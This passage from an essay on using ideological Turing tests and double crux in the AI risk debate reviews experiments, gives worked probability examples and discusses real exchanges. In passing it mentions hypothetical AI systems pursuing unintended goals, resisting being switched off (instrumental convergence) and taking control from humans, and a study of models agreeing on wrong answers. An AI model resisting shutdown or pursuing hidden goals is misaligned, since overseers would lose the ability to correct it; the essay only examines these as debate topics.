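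Real and fake statements did differ, however. Most of the statistical methods Nichols tried also did no better than chance, but a lasso regression, which picks the most useful predictors out of a long list, was right about 70% of the time. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1 if the model made both kinds of error equally often. Adding BERT, an early language model, improved the results further. We can't tell from the accuracy whether the imitators got their opponents' beliefs wrong or just wrote in a different style. One reader who tried the online version recognised a real statement because it was long and rambling and included a very specific local anecdote.

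In *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) offered partisans on both sides of the American health care debate an incentive to describe the most common arguments for and against Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law. He then used language-processing software to compare the imitations with the real arguments. The partisans had only a limited ability to imitate the other side, and they were also poor at telling real arguments from imitations. Yeomans's conclusion was gloomier than Mastroianni's, but in both experiments software found differences that people mostly missed.

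### Why the results differ

Dawes and Brand asked judges whether they agreed with a statement, which is quite different from asking judges to detect fakes, as Mastroianni did. Suppose a skeptic, writing as someone concerned about AI, gives the reason "AI companies are moving too fast." Most concerned people would agree, so the skeptic would pass an agreement test. But plenty of people who dismiss extinction risk would agree too, so passing doesn't show that the skeptic knows why anyone expects extinction. An agreement test can also fail a real believer. A concerned researcher who thinks that no current safety method will ever work might get low ratings from more optimistic allies, even though none of them would doubt the researcher's sincerity.

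Brand and colleagues also edited the reasons before anyone rated them, removing insults and changing third person to first. One participant's description of a vaccine opponent as "one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic" became "I think I will become magnetic". A judge looking for fakes would have caught the original at once. The edited version tests only whether the participant knows what reasons vaccine opponents give.

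Mastroianni and his colleagues suggest that Yeomans's participants may have done worse than theirs because of the topic, or because they had to list arguments rather than write a whole statement. The format can't be the full explanation, because Brand's participants also wrote lists and did fairly well. The topic seems more important. Americans constantly hear what Democrats and Republicans stand for, but far fewer can explain the arguments about a complicated insurance law like Obamacare. AI risk is probably more like Obamacare, since most people have never had to explain why training might give an AI system the wrong goals. But an ITT on AI risk would probably involve people who work in the field, and none of the four experiments tested specialists.

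Longer statements might make imitation harder by giving people more chances to make a mistake. Mastroianni and his colleagues mention 1,000 words as a possibility, but note that real believers might also struggle to stay convincing for that long. If the acceptance rates of real and imitated statements fell by the same amount, a longer test would take more work without telling them apart any better.

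The experiments also had conflicting results about what bad imitations look like. Vietnam hawks thought doves made them sound too extreme. Yeomans found that imitations were generally less extreme than real arguments, and Mastroianni's readers rated fake statements as just as partisan as real ones. Telling judges to look for exaggeration would therefore be a mistake. A reader of Caplan's post about the hawks and doves suggested that the people doves think of as hawks may not be the people who call themselves hawks. The same could easily happen with AI risk. A skeptic might describe Yudkowsky's views accurately and still sound too extreme to judges who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

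### Passing and staying opposed

People can imitate a view without having any sympathy for it. Experimental History recounts the extreme case of Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs who posed as a white supremacist on the telephone in 1978. He was so convincing that the local chapter of the Ku Klux Klan tried to put him in charge. In the party experiment, committed Democrats and Republicans imitated the other party as well as people with weak loyalties did, so there was no sign that those who could pass were close to changing sides.

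In Brand's study, people who passed tended to think better of their opponents, though the effect was often tiny. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, the size of the gap depended on the criterion for passing. Under the relative criterion, 58% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 56% of those who failed. Under the absolute criterion, which unfairly penalised vegans, the figures were 70% and 44%.

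Trying to pass may also change what people think. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 students argue for either their own position or the opposite one on divisive issues such as abortion law. Each student wrote a statement or debated in an anonymous chat, and other participants later judged who was pretending. Students who wrote for the opposite side moved towards it by 0.91 standard deviations on average. Two to six weeks later, the shift was still 0.73 for the writers and 0.50 for those who had debated. Students who wrote in favour of their own position hardly moved. However, the writing groups had only 52 people in total, and the researchers ran the writing sessions after the debates instead of randomly assigning students to write or debate.

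At the follow-up, just under half of those who had argued for the opposite side were closer to it than before the exercise. The rest had not moved towards it, so it is still normal to argue for a view and continue to reject it. The judges' ratings of authenticity did not predict how far people moved, which suggests that the shift comes from building the case and has little to do with how well they do it. An organiser should ask participants for their probability of an AI catastrophe before the test, immediately afterwards and again a few weeks later, because the test itself may change the size of the disagreement.

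Experience of a debate seems to help less than one might expect. Brand and colleagues found no evidence for their predictions that people who often researched a topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, would be more likely to pass. On vaccines, people who discussed the topic often were slightly less likely to pass. Yeomans found that politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side's arguments but no better at describing their opponents'. These measures are crude, and someone who researches AI risk every week may read only people they already agree with. Still, an organiser can't assume that two researchers understand each other just because they have argued for ten years.

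### Mimicry and understanding

The economist Noah Smith argued in 2014, on his blog Noahpinion, that even a good score would show very little. He says an ideology has a limited set of questions and answers, so a person could memorise the answers without understanding them. He compares this to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His example is Austrian economics, a school that starts from the axiom that humans act. If a judge asked him why we must accept this axiom, he could reword a passage from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes the school. He thinks there's a decent chance the judge would take him for a real Austrian, although the passage makes no sense to him.

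Language models have strengthened this objection. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a short biography of a speaker on *Question Time*, a British political debate programme, and told it to answer a question as that person. People rated the imitations as more authentic than the speakers' real answers. Judges compare a statement with their idea of the speaker, which a good mimic can match better than the speaker does.

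The best reply to Smith came from two of his readers. One pointed out that students can also pass exams by memorising answers, and the other said that mathematics professors get round this by changing a familiar problem so that only someone who understands the material can solve it. Judges in an ITT can do the same. For example, someone who has memorised the idea of instrumental convergence can say that an AI would resist being switched off because it couldn't finish its task. A judge could then ask whether this still applies to an AI whose only goal expires at midnight. The memorised answer doesn't cover that case, but someone who understands the argument can work out that this AI has no use for surviving past midnight, though it may still have a reason to resist being switched off before then.

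None of the four experiments included questions like this. A 100-word statement on why someone is a Republican can consist almost entirely of slogans, and so can three reasons for leaving the EU. In principle, we can learn more from a fail than from a pass on such a short test. Suppose that 95% of people who understand a view would pass, and so would 80% of those who know only its slogans. If a participant is equally likely to be in either group, a pass raises the chance that they understand the view from 50% to only 54%, while a fail lowers it to 20%. With harder questions, which 70% of the first group and 20% of the second could answer, a pass would raise that chance to 78%.

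Failing doesn't prove that someone misunderstands the other side. A person can know every argument but lack the right political mood, as Caplan feared he would. In *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, the blogger who took second place in the social justice contest reports that his imitation of an opponent convinced 75% of readers. But among the statements by supporters of social justice, the one he wrote as himself tied for the one rated most likely to be fake. He thinks he may have written it too quickly and made it too short.

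Some of Smith's other objections have held up less well. He said that real ITTs were impractical because they need anonymity and a supply of certified believers, but Libresco was already running hers, and Mastroianni's and Brand's teams have since tested hundreds of people. He also said that the physicist Alan Sokal had passed a kind of ITT by getting a deliberately nonsensical article into a cultural studies journal. According to two of Smith's readers, the editors later said they had been interested because the author was a physicist. If that's right, Sokal succeeded as a friendly outsider rather than by passing as one of them.

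His complaint about how people use the idea is harder to answer. When someone says "I bet you couldn't pass an ideological Turing test", Smith thinks they are usually asking for an advantage in the debate, because the opponent has to adopt their terms and some of their premises before making any criticism. This is a danger in the AI risk debate, where a skeptic may think it's a mistake to describe a language model as an agent with goals. If the concerned side won't listen to that objection until the skeptic can argue fluently in those terms, it is using the test to avoid the objection.

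### Whether passing is evidence about who is right

Caplan claims on Econlib that a view is less likely to be true if people can explain it and still reject it. This makes some sense, because people who learn good arguments for a true view should tend to accept it. When someone learns the arguments and still rejects the view, that is a small piece of evidence against it.

Suppose that 60% of people who understand both sides of the AI risk debate end up with the true view, whichever that is, and 40% end up with the false one. Each skeptic who passes then multiplies the odds that skepticism is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each concerned person who passes divides them by 1.5. If ten people from each side pass, the effects cancel out and the odds don't change.

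If 12 skeptics and eight concerned people passed, the odds would shift in the skeptics' favour by 1.5⁴, or about 5. This assumes that the organiser chose participants without regard to their views and that the 20 people reached their views independently, which is doubtful because people in the field read the same essays. In practice an organiser usually invites equal numbers from each side, so if nearly everyone passes, the result is determined by who was invited. To use Caplan's rule properly, we would need to know how many people hold each view in a random sample of those who understand both. That would be a survey of informed opinion, and the ITT would only be used to check who is informed.

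Caplan's rule also can't count against both sides if their views cover all the possibilities. For example, "AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century" and "AI will not cause one" can't both become less likely. Two estimates of the probability, such as 20% and 0.1%, can both become less credible, but only if another estimate, perhaps 3%, becomes more credible.

One might hope to learn something when one side passes and the other fails. The Vietnam experiment came closest to this, since hawks imitated doves slightly better than doves imitated hawks. By Caplan's rule that would be a point in favour of the hawks, but it's hard to see how it could tell us anything about whether the United States should have been fighting in Vietnam. There are more ordinary explanations for such a difference. One of Caplan's readers, an American Jew, was sure that he could pass for a Christian much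 more easily than his Christian friends could pass for Jews, because people in a minority grow up surrounded by the majority's culture. (Brand and colleagues looked for a minority advantage of this kind and found no evidence of one.)

Some views are also easier to imitate than others. A commenter on Noahpinion pointed out that a UFO enthusiast could pass as a skeptic by saying that there has never been any good evidence, while a skeptic would have to learn many arbitrary stories to pass as an enthusiast. Because the enthusiast can explain skepticism and still reject it, while the skeptic fails the test, Caplan's rule favours belief in UFOs. Caplan warned that his criterion works badly for "highly idiosyncratic views", which may cover this case. But something similar could happen with AI risk, where the concerned side has built up a large technical vocabulary over two decades and many skeptics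 never needed one. If concerned people were better imitators, that might only show that they had less to learn.

*On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a stricter test that would connect passing more closely with the truth. The imitator would have to defend the opposing view in a long debate, under questioning by experts, and answer every argument they would normally use against it. They could not leave out relevant information or make the other side look irrational. According to the post, anyone who passed can't have a knockdown argument against the view, because they would have had to answer it and the experts would have seen them fail.

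This seems right, but a commenter pointed out that people can fail the stricter test even when they understand the other side. Suppose a concerned researcher knows of an experiment that would change a particular skeptic's mind, and the skeptic hasn't heard of it. The researcher understands the skeptic's view but can't pass the stricter test for it, because there is no honest way to defend the view against the experiment. The ordinary test is therefore better for finding out whether two sides understand each other.

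### Tests on AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a blind, scored ITT on AI risk. LessWrong's list of posts about ITTs, the most obvious place to look, includes results from a test on vegetarianism but nothing similar on AI. Somebody may have run one privately or published it elsewhere.

The closest thing is a game from LessWrong meetups in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem, which Joshua Fox described in *Ideological Turing Test* (2018). A volunteer picks a topic and speaks for 90 seconds in favour and 90 seconds against. They take 20 seconds to prepare each speech, so that the preparation time doesn't reveal which side comes more easily. The audience votes on whether each speech was convincing and on what the speaker really thinks, and then the speaker tells them. One suggested topic was "AI Foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability in a short time. Fox doesn't report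 any scores, and they would have been hard to interpret because the voters were whoever had come to the meetup.

Fox noticed that the guessing only works if the audience doesn't already know the speaker's opinion, and that topics where people's opinions are unknown tend to be less controversial. Many AI researchers have published their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, so a test among them would need anonymous written answers. It would also need its own baseline, because the four experiments tested ordinary people on familiar political topics and offer no pass rate for comparison.

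## How to run a double crux and check that the crux is real

Two people who can each pass the other's ITT can use double crux to look for the belief their disagreement depends on. They agree on a question, make it concrete, list their cruxes and look for overlap. They then test the best candidate by each imagining they are wrong about it, and either investigate it or start again. The example below follows Ann, who is concerned about AI, and Ben, who is skeptical.

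### From an argument to a candidate

Ann says that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives, and Ben replies that this is hype. To avoid going back and forth like this, they first agree on a question: how likely is AI to cause an existential catastrophe?

They answer in numbers, because people can agree on words and mean different things. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write in a report that something was a "serious possibility", and he later found that some of them meant 20% and others 80%. Ann says 26% and Ben says 3.9%. (Nobody's real estimate is that precise, but exact figures make the arithmetic below easier to follow.)

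Next they make the question concrete by counting only existential catastrophes, as usually defined, that AI causes before 2100. Sabien also recommends discussing actions where possible, because people find it easier to judge which of two things to do first than to agree on which is better in general. So Ann and Ben also ask whether governments should pause the training of more powerful AI systems. Both would support a pause if they put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. If they had named very different thresholds, they would have found a disagreement that no forecast could settle.

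They then write down their cruxes separately. Ann writes that AI systems will have goals nobody intended, that developers won't notice in time, and that competition will keep companies from stopping. Ben writes that training gives developers good control over what a system does, and that progress will be slow enough for them to fix faults as they appear. Each lists only beliefs that would change their own mind if they turned out to be false. In an ordinary argument, people have a reason to list other points too. Sabien describes someone burying their true crux in a list of 11 points, hoping the other person will waste time on the rest.

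Ann's first point conflicts with Ben's, so they turn the conflict into a statement, C: "advanced AI systems will by default pursue goals their developers did not intend". They define terms here too, taking "by default" to mean with training methods much like today's, and counting something as a goal only if the system keeps pursuing it when developers try to correct it. Otherwise Ann might count a chatbot's habit of flattering people as a goal while Ben pictures a plot to seize power, and they would disagree about C only because they read it differently.

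Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, describes a simple way to test such a statement in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*. A facilitator restates Ann's point until she agrees the restatement is right, then asks whether she would change her mind if the point were false. The facilitator then asks Ben whether he believes the point, and whether he would change his mind if it were true. If Ben doesn't believe it, and both he and Ann say they would change their minds, they have a double crux. Tyre suggests starting with the person who makes the more positive claim, here Ann.

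Each of the four questions can take 15 minutes, because people tend to talk around their point for several paragraphs and the facilitator has to reduce this to one sentence they enthusiastically accept. Tyre usually sets aside at least four hours for a real disagreement, and spends most of that time dealing with defensiveness and translating one person's ideas into the other's terms. A 45-minute conference slot may be just long enough to agree on definitions.

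### Checking the crux with numbers

CFAR's handbook tells both people to spend time "inhabiting" each side of a candidate before they accept it. Ann should imagine finding out that C is false, and Ben that it is true. But it is easy to say "yes, that would change my mind" without knowing how far. If both can put rough probabilities on C and on what follows from it, they can work that out:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe if not C)

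Ann gives C a probability of 0.6. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if C is true and at 5% if it is false, because people could still misuse AI that does what it's told. Her estimate is therefore 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26, or 26%. Ben gives C a probability of 0.1 and puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if C is true and 1% if it is false. His estimate is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039, or 3.9%.

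Each of them now uses the other's probability for C and keeps everything else the same. Ben's estimate would rise to 18.4%, closing about two thirds of the gap. Ann's would fall to 8.5%, closing about 79% of it. Both would cross the 10% line and change their minds about a pause, so C is a double crux.

Now suppose Ben is much more optimistic about what happens if C is true. He still gives C a probability of 0.1, but he puts the chance of catastrophe at only 2% if C is true and 0.5% if it is false. His overall estimate is 0.65%, and adopting Ann's probability for C would raise it only to 1.4%. C is now a crux only for Ann, even though she and Ben disagree about C as much as before.

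| | P(C) | Catastrophe if C | Catastrophe if not C | Own estimate | Estimate with the other's P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 40% | 5% | 26% | 8.5% |
| Ben | 0.1 | 30% | 1% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| Ben, if more optimistic | 0.1 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.65% | 1.4% |

Each person's estimate moves by the difference between the two values of P(C), multiplied by the difference that C makes to that estimate. For Ann this is 0.5 × 35, or 17.5 percentage points. For Ben, who is more optimistic, it is 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75 points. Two people can therefore disagree strongly about something that hardly affects one person's estimate, and they will probably not notice unless they ask for the conditional estimates.

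It is best to decide in advance how far an estimate must move to count. Half of the gap, or enough to change someone's mind about a policy, is a reasonable standard. The choice of scale matters when probabilities are small. The more optimistic Ben closes only 3% of the gap in percentage points, but his estimate more than doubles.

Adopting the other person's probability for C can affect a disagreement differently from learning whether C is true. If Ann and the original Ben learned that C was true, their estimates would be 40% and 30%. If they learned that it was false, their estimates would be 5% and 1%. Either answer would narrow their current 22-point gap. With the more optimistic Ben, learning that C was true would leave them at 40% and 2%, widening the gap from about 25 points to 38, so years of successful research into C could leave them further apart. An organiser should ask for both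 calculations. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put similar questions to real forecasters.

If C passes, Ann and Ben can agree on what evidence would change their estimates of P(C), then start looking for it. Ben might say he would raise his to 0.4 if independent testers kept finding hidden goals in systems trained in the usual way. Ann might say she would lower hers to 0.3 if reliable tools for inspecting systems found no such goals.

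People doing a double crux should also read what others have found out. A reader of CFAR's handbook complained that rationalists with no medical knowledge had used double crux to discuss whether a surgeon was operating correctly. They searched their existing beliefs for a testable one instead of reading a book on surgery.

If C fails, as it does with the more optimistic Ben, they look for another crux. They start with the largest difference left in the table, which is the chance of catastrophe if C is true (40% for Ann and 2% for Ben). When Ann asks about it, Ben says that developers would notice the unintended goals and correct them before a system became powerful enough to do much harm. That claim becomes the new candidate.

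### Candidates that pass but don't help

The arithmetic can't show whether a crux is useful. Suppose Ann and Ben had chosen "AI systems will permanently take control of the world from humans". Both might put the chance of catastrophe near 100% if this is true and near zero if it is false, so swapping probabilities would close nearly the whole gap. But the statement is almost the same as the one they started with, and no easier to investigate. A participant in one of Tyre's training sessions had this problem when discussing whether advertising does more harm than good. The pair's double crux was how bad the bad parts of advertising are. The participant thought it would have helped to find several cruxes and pick the most substantial one.

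Another commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* points out that a belief can pass the test without being the reason for anyone's view. Ben might doubt C because he already thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or he might doubt both because he has seen many predictions about AI fail. In either case, proof of C would make him less confident, but it wouldn't address his original reason, and he would be confused about where he had gone wrong. Asking Ben what first made him doubt that AI was dangerous may lead to a better crux.

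Some people won't imagine being wrong. One of Tyre's readers described asking someone to suppose that vaccines caused autism, and being told only that vaccines don't. Another said that most exchanges go this way, including those between reasonable people about artificial general intelligence and existential risk. Tyre agrees that this is a problem and says it gets worse in public, where "that would change my mind" can sound like an endorsement. A skeptic who tells an audience "if C were true, I'd put the chance of extinction at 30%" may see only the second half quoted the next day. It is safer to talk in private and let both people approve anything that is published.

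Refusing to answer can also mean that the question mixes two things together. Tyre once asked someone whether they would think differently about the Black Lives Matter protests if the leaders were wrong about how to bring about change. The conversation kept drifting away from the question. The person saw the protests partly as a strategy and partly as an expression of pain, and did not want to say that people should keep quiet about their pain because a strategy was mistaken. Similarly, an AI researcher may resist imagining that C is true because it seems to imply that their own work has been reckless. The facilitator can ask about the systems first and leave the question of blame for later.

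### Whether considered beliefs have cruxes

A LessWrong user called Thrasymachus raised a more basic objection in reply to Sabien, arguing that most carefully considered beliefs have no crux. On a difficult subject, such as whether God exists or what the top rate of tax should be, a thoughtful person usually has many reasons on each side, and none of them is decisive. If someone refuted the best argument for atheism, many atheists would become a little less confident but remain atheists. Single cruxes should therefore be rare, and cruxes shared by two people rarer still.

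Cruxes can also be one-sided. Thrasymachus had a bet with another researcher, Carl Shulman, about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good work. Thrasymachus expected to change their mind substantially if they lost, but thought Shulman might lose and still have a good opinion of the institute for other reasons. The more optimistic Ben is in Shulman's position.

Thrasymachus also proposed a test. Suppose that you hold a belief B, and that you would give it up if you stopped believing C. Then B can't be true unless C is, by your own account, so you can't consistently be more confident of B than of C:

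P(B) ≤ P(C)

If a conclusion depends entirely on a crux, nobody should be more confident in the conclusion than in the crux. Ann breaks this rule if she is 90% sure that governments should pause AI development and names C as her crux, but gives C only 60%. Either she is too confident about the pause or she has reasons for it that don't depend on C. Thrasymachus predicted that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would break this rule. Any organiser can check this by asking for both probabilities, but the rule applies only to cruxes in this strict sense. In the calculation above, Ann still sees a 5% chance of catastrophe without C, so C is a crux for her only by degree.

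Double crux might mislead people as well as waste their time. If good reasoners usually rely on many considerations, then someone who discovers that their view depends on one debatable claim should be alarmed, and should check whether experts give that claim the same weight. Two people who celebrate finding a double crux may both be giving it too much weight, so they could settle it correctly and still move away from the truth. Thrasymachus prefers an approach they have seen good philosophers use, in which each person names the considerations that matter most to them and the two start with those most likely to change somebody's mind. When a topic stops being productive, they move to the next, and nobody expects a single topic to decide the matter.

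Tyre replied that many reasons often depend on one unstated assumption. He has plenty of evidence, including textbooks and school experiments, that a falling object accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared. If he learned that he was standing on the Moon, that evidence would still be sound, but it would no longer apply to the objects falling around him. Two people may likewise agree about the evidence and disagree about which of it applies. He also described a real conversation in which one person was astonished to learn that the other expected immigration to stay about the same if the United States opened its borders. This was a double crux, and they resolved it with published statistics and a rough calculation.

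Sabien replied that most people don't weigh their reasons as carefully as Thrasymachus supposes. He thought they have one reason that matters much more than the rest, and collect the others afterwards because a long list looks more convincing. He accepted that careful reasoners would therefore get less out of the exercise. He said he would value the technique highly if people could find a double crux in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving it up if the figure was only 10% to 25%.

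Both instructors acknowledged limits to the technique. Tyre said that double crux is hard to use, that people often fail to find one, and that he was not convinced it was the best method. He more often tried to understand the other person's intuitions without asking them to follow any procedure. He had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but most of the cases he remembered were between CFAR staff, who knew the technique very well. Sabien admitted that CFAR's written material was not enough to teach double crux and that some workshop participants went home confused. He saw the technique as a way to give beginners, within a few hours, perhaps a quarter of a lifelong philosopher's skill.

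Tyre thinks the technique works best when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do and haven't thought much about it yet. A debate between AI researchers who have published on the subject for ten years is almost the opposite. Even if Tyre and Sabien are right about most disagreements, the many-reasons objection probably applies to this one.

It may also apply more to one side. The case for concern is often a chain in which AI systems acquire unintended goals, developers fail to correct them, and catastrophe follows. Someone who accepts the whole chain has a crux at every link, because breaking any one would make catastrophe much less likely, while someone who doubts several links may have no single crux.

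The more optimistic Ben is an example of this. Let D be the statement that developers will fail to notice and correct unintended goals in time. If C is true, Ann gives D a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.04. Suppose both think that such a failure would lead to catastrophe half of the time, and that C is harmless without such a failure. This gives the 40% and 2% in the table. Adopting Ann's view of C alone would raise Ben's probability of catastrophe from 0.65% to 1.4%, and adopting her view of D alone would raise it to about 4.5%. Adopting both would raise it to about 24%, almost as high as Ann's. Ben is open to persuasion, but a facilitator who tested one statement at a time would find nothing that moved him very far, and might conclude that he was stubborn.

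The solution is to test statements together as well as separately. Sabien's original essay allows for this. He advises someone with eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. Thrasymachus would object that this is no longer double crux, because so many combinations would be enough that the pair has no single point to focus on. That seems fair, but the disagreement is mostly about what to call the method. Ann and Ben can still focus on one point at a time if they rank C and D by how far each would move them and discuss them in that order.

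### Evidence that it works

At CFAR workshops, instructors gave pairs about 20 minutes to find a disagreement and look for a double crux. Of 124 participants who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, 49% said they had found one. This is within the range that Sabien hoped for, but the participants had chosen their own topics and judged their own success. On average they rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10, with little difference between those who reported finding a double crux (8.1) and those who didn't (7.6).

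Thrasymachus gave these reports very little weight, because CFAR's staff invented the technique and benefited if people thought it worked, and many participants had spent a lot of money to attend. Practitioners of alternative medicine can have satisfied customers too. Sabien mentioned an informal comparison at one workshop, where half the participants learned double crux and the other half discussed how conversations go wrong and what a good one looks like. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But nobody had told the other group to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, and Sabien acknowledged that this could account for the difference.

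No one appears to have published a controlled trial of double crux with people. The closest experiment used language models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models that disagreed about difficult exam questions either defend fixed positions or look for the crux together. A weaker model that read the discussion picked the right answer 62.1% of the time after the cooperative version and 49.2% after the debate. It was right 57.0% of the time when it read arguments the two models had written independently, so much of the advantage came from avoiding the debate. The cooperative models agreed in at least 96% of cases, often on a wrong answer. Ann and Ben could also talk each other into a shared mistake, and a facilitator who counts agreements would record it as a success.

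### When people disagree about what counts as evidence

Suppose that C passes every check, and Ann and Ben ask each other why they give it such different probabilities. Ann relies on a theoretical argument that training rewards a system for behaving well in tests, whatever its goals are. Ben relies on the record of engineers finding and fixing faults in earlier technologies. This leads them to a new candidate crux, that theoretical arguments are a good guide to systems that don't exist yet. It may well be a double crux, but when they try to settle it, Ann will offer a theoretical argument for trusting theory and Ben will point to theoretical predictions that failed, so each will be using standards of evidence that the other has just questioned.

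A commenter on Sabien's essay raised this objection soon after he published it, arguing that if two people have different standards, double crux will always lead them back to epistemology, with no shared method for going further. Others doubted that any method could reliably resolve such a dispute. One suggested looking at how people came to hold their beliefs before they had a theory to justify them. For example, Ben may trust the historical record because he spent years fixing software that others had called hopeless. If Ann learns this, she can at least ask whether that software resembles advanced AI in the ways that matter, which is a more ordinary question than whether history is a good guide in general.

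A more formal approach comes from adversarial collaboration, in which opponents run a study together after agreeing on methods and on what would count as evidence. These studies normally end in an experiment, but McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose a version for disputes that experiments can't readily settle. One person advocates a theory and the other criticizes it. They first identify the theory's weak points and try to agree on what evidence or reasoning would change their views. The critic then builds a steelman of the theory and afterwards develops objections to it, and the advocate checks both for accuracy. The advocate tries to answer the objections using only ideas that supporters of the theory have already published.

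The collaboration succeeds if the advocate admits that the theory needs revising, or if the critic admits that the advocate has met an objection with a new and non-obvious argument. Neither has to change sides. McQueen, a philosopher, and Müller, a physicist, tried this on each other's theories. In the first project, they examined a proposal McQueen had developed in which consciousness causes quantum states to collapse. Müller questioned whether it would remain practical to test. With a neutral mediator, they worked through the simplest possible case and found that the proposal needed surprisingly many extra terms in its equations.

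The first step may fail for Ann and Ben because they can't agree in advance on what reasoning would count. But the later steps need less common ground, because the critic can argue from the advocate's standards. Ann could temporarily accept that history is the best guide, and ask Ben for a past technology whose faults actively hid from the people testing it. If he finds a good example, perhaps bacteria that evolved resistance to antibiotics, they can look at how well people coped. If he can't, he may have to admit that his argument needs something besides history. Ben could likewise ask Ann which observations her theory rules out, and whether today's systems fit the theory. Each can learn something without first persuading the other, although both may finish with better arguments for the views they already held.

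McQueen and Müller, both academics who work on the foundations of physics, developed the template from their own two projects. The template may not work as well between people with less in common.

### Using AI to look for cruxes

Much of the work in a double crux is clerical, such as extracting claims from long arguments and working out which ones conflict. Language models can do some of this. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which they helped two camps of scientists who had been arguing in the journal *PNAS*.

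The dispute was about why people who look at a display of faces overestimate how many belong to an ethnic minority. One question was whether they overestimate even more when that group is also a minority where they live. The researchers used language models to extract and organise each camp's claims, which helped to identify the central disagreements. The models also suggested initial designs for experiments. The researchers refined these designs and ran two preregistered experiments, varying both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the number of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

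Mellers and colleagues did not run the same collaboration without AI, so nobody can say how much the models contributed. Unlike Ann and Ben, the scientists also had a question they could answer with pictures of faces and a few groups of volunteers. The models may have made it easier to find the right experiment, but the new evidence came from the experiment itself.

For a double crux on AI risk, an organiser could give a model several essays by each participant and ask it to list the claims on which they conflict. The participants should correct the list before using it, because a model can misstate a view or add a premise that its author never held. This may have happened when Koçak and colleagues' models filled in values that podcast guests had left unstated. Even a corrected list contains only candidate cruxes. It would include C for both versions of Ben, and only his own conditional estimates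 would show whether C was a crux for him.

Mellers and colleagues suggest that AI can serve as an impartial observer and make a collaboration seem fairer. This is harder when the subject is AI itself, because the companies that make the leading models have a stake in the answer, and Ann and Ben may each suspect that a model is biased towards the other side. They could run the same essays through models from two or three companies and compare the lists, or have one person from each side read the essays and draw up a list by hand.

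## How AI risk debaters have used the exercises

Real debaters rarely follow the steps that Ann and Ben followed. They usually argue in a chat room, on a podcast or in essays, and use only one part of an exercise. Five questions help us judge what we can learn from such an exchange. Did anyone restate the other side's view? Did the other side accept the restatement? Were there judges who didn't know who was speaking? Did the two sides name a crux? Did anyone change their mind?

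### A double crux with an audience

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and blogger, did a double crux with John Salvatier in front of other CFAR alumni in August 2017. The topic was the rationality community rather than AI. Salvatier thought one of Constantin's blog posts had undervalued the community's intellectual side. Constantin describes the exchange in *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017).

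Constantin doubted that the rationalists' intellectual projects were making much progress, and thought it would be reasonable to start fresh. Salvatier was working on one such project, about how creative thinking works and how to improve it, so they used it as a test case. Constantin pointed out that he had no papers or write-up to show for it. Salvatier replied that she overvalued formality, because the early phase of playing with an idea matters more than the work that follows. After some discussion, she came to agree with him on that point.

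But she still wanted to know how she could tell that he was making progress. They ended with a double crux about whether projects like his were finding better ways to think. Both agreed that the community should support such projects if they were. He believed that they were, but she had not seen evidence that convinced her.

This fits CFAR's definition well, and Constantin changed her mind on a substantial point. But they did not resolve the crux, partly because they wanted different kinds of evidence. Constantin asked for results that someone else could check, as when a programmer publishes a speed test with the code. Salvatier relied at least partly on his own experience, since he thought training his creative thinking had made him a better programmer. Ann and Ben met a similar obstacle when they asked each other why they disagreed about C.

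Constantin's post gives only her own account of the conversation, so a reader can't check whether Salvatier accepted her version of his view. One person who had asked for a worked example of double crux was sent the post and complained that it had the lessons but not the conversation. An audience member objected that, however much they identified with either speaker, neither represented them, and the speakers could have changed each other's minds without addressing anything they, as a listener, cared about. Likewise, a successful double crux between one concerned researcher and one skeptic would settle the disagreement between those two people but not between their camps.

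Constantin had also published a skeptical essay about AI that February, *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017). It contains a belief that could serve as a shared crux, though she wrote it as an ordinary essay, without a partner. She argued that AI could not match human intelligence until it could reason about objects and concepts, and that researchers would probably have to understand how concepts work before building a system that learned them. She expected that if human-level AI came within about a hundred years, it would need a conceptual breakthrough, not just larger versions of existing systems.

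Judging that forecast requires agreeing on what counts as a breakthrough. Constantin counted backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, as a major advance, and several specialised network designs as minor ones. Four months later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone who considers the transformer a major advance could say she was right to expect one, but others could call it just another network design and credit scaling with most of the progress.

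### Yudkowsky and the people who summarised him

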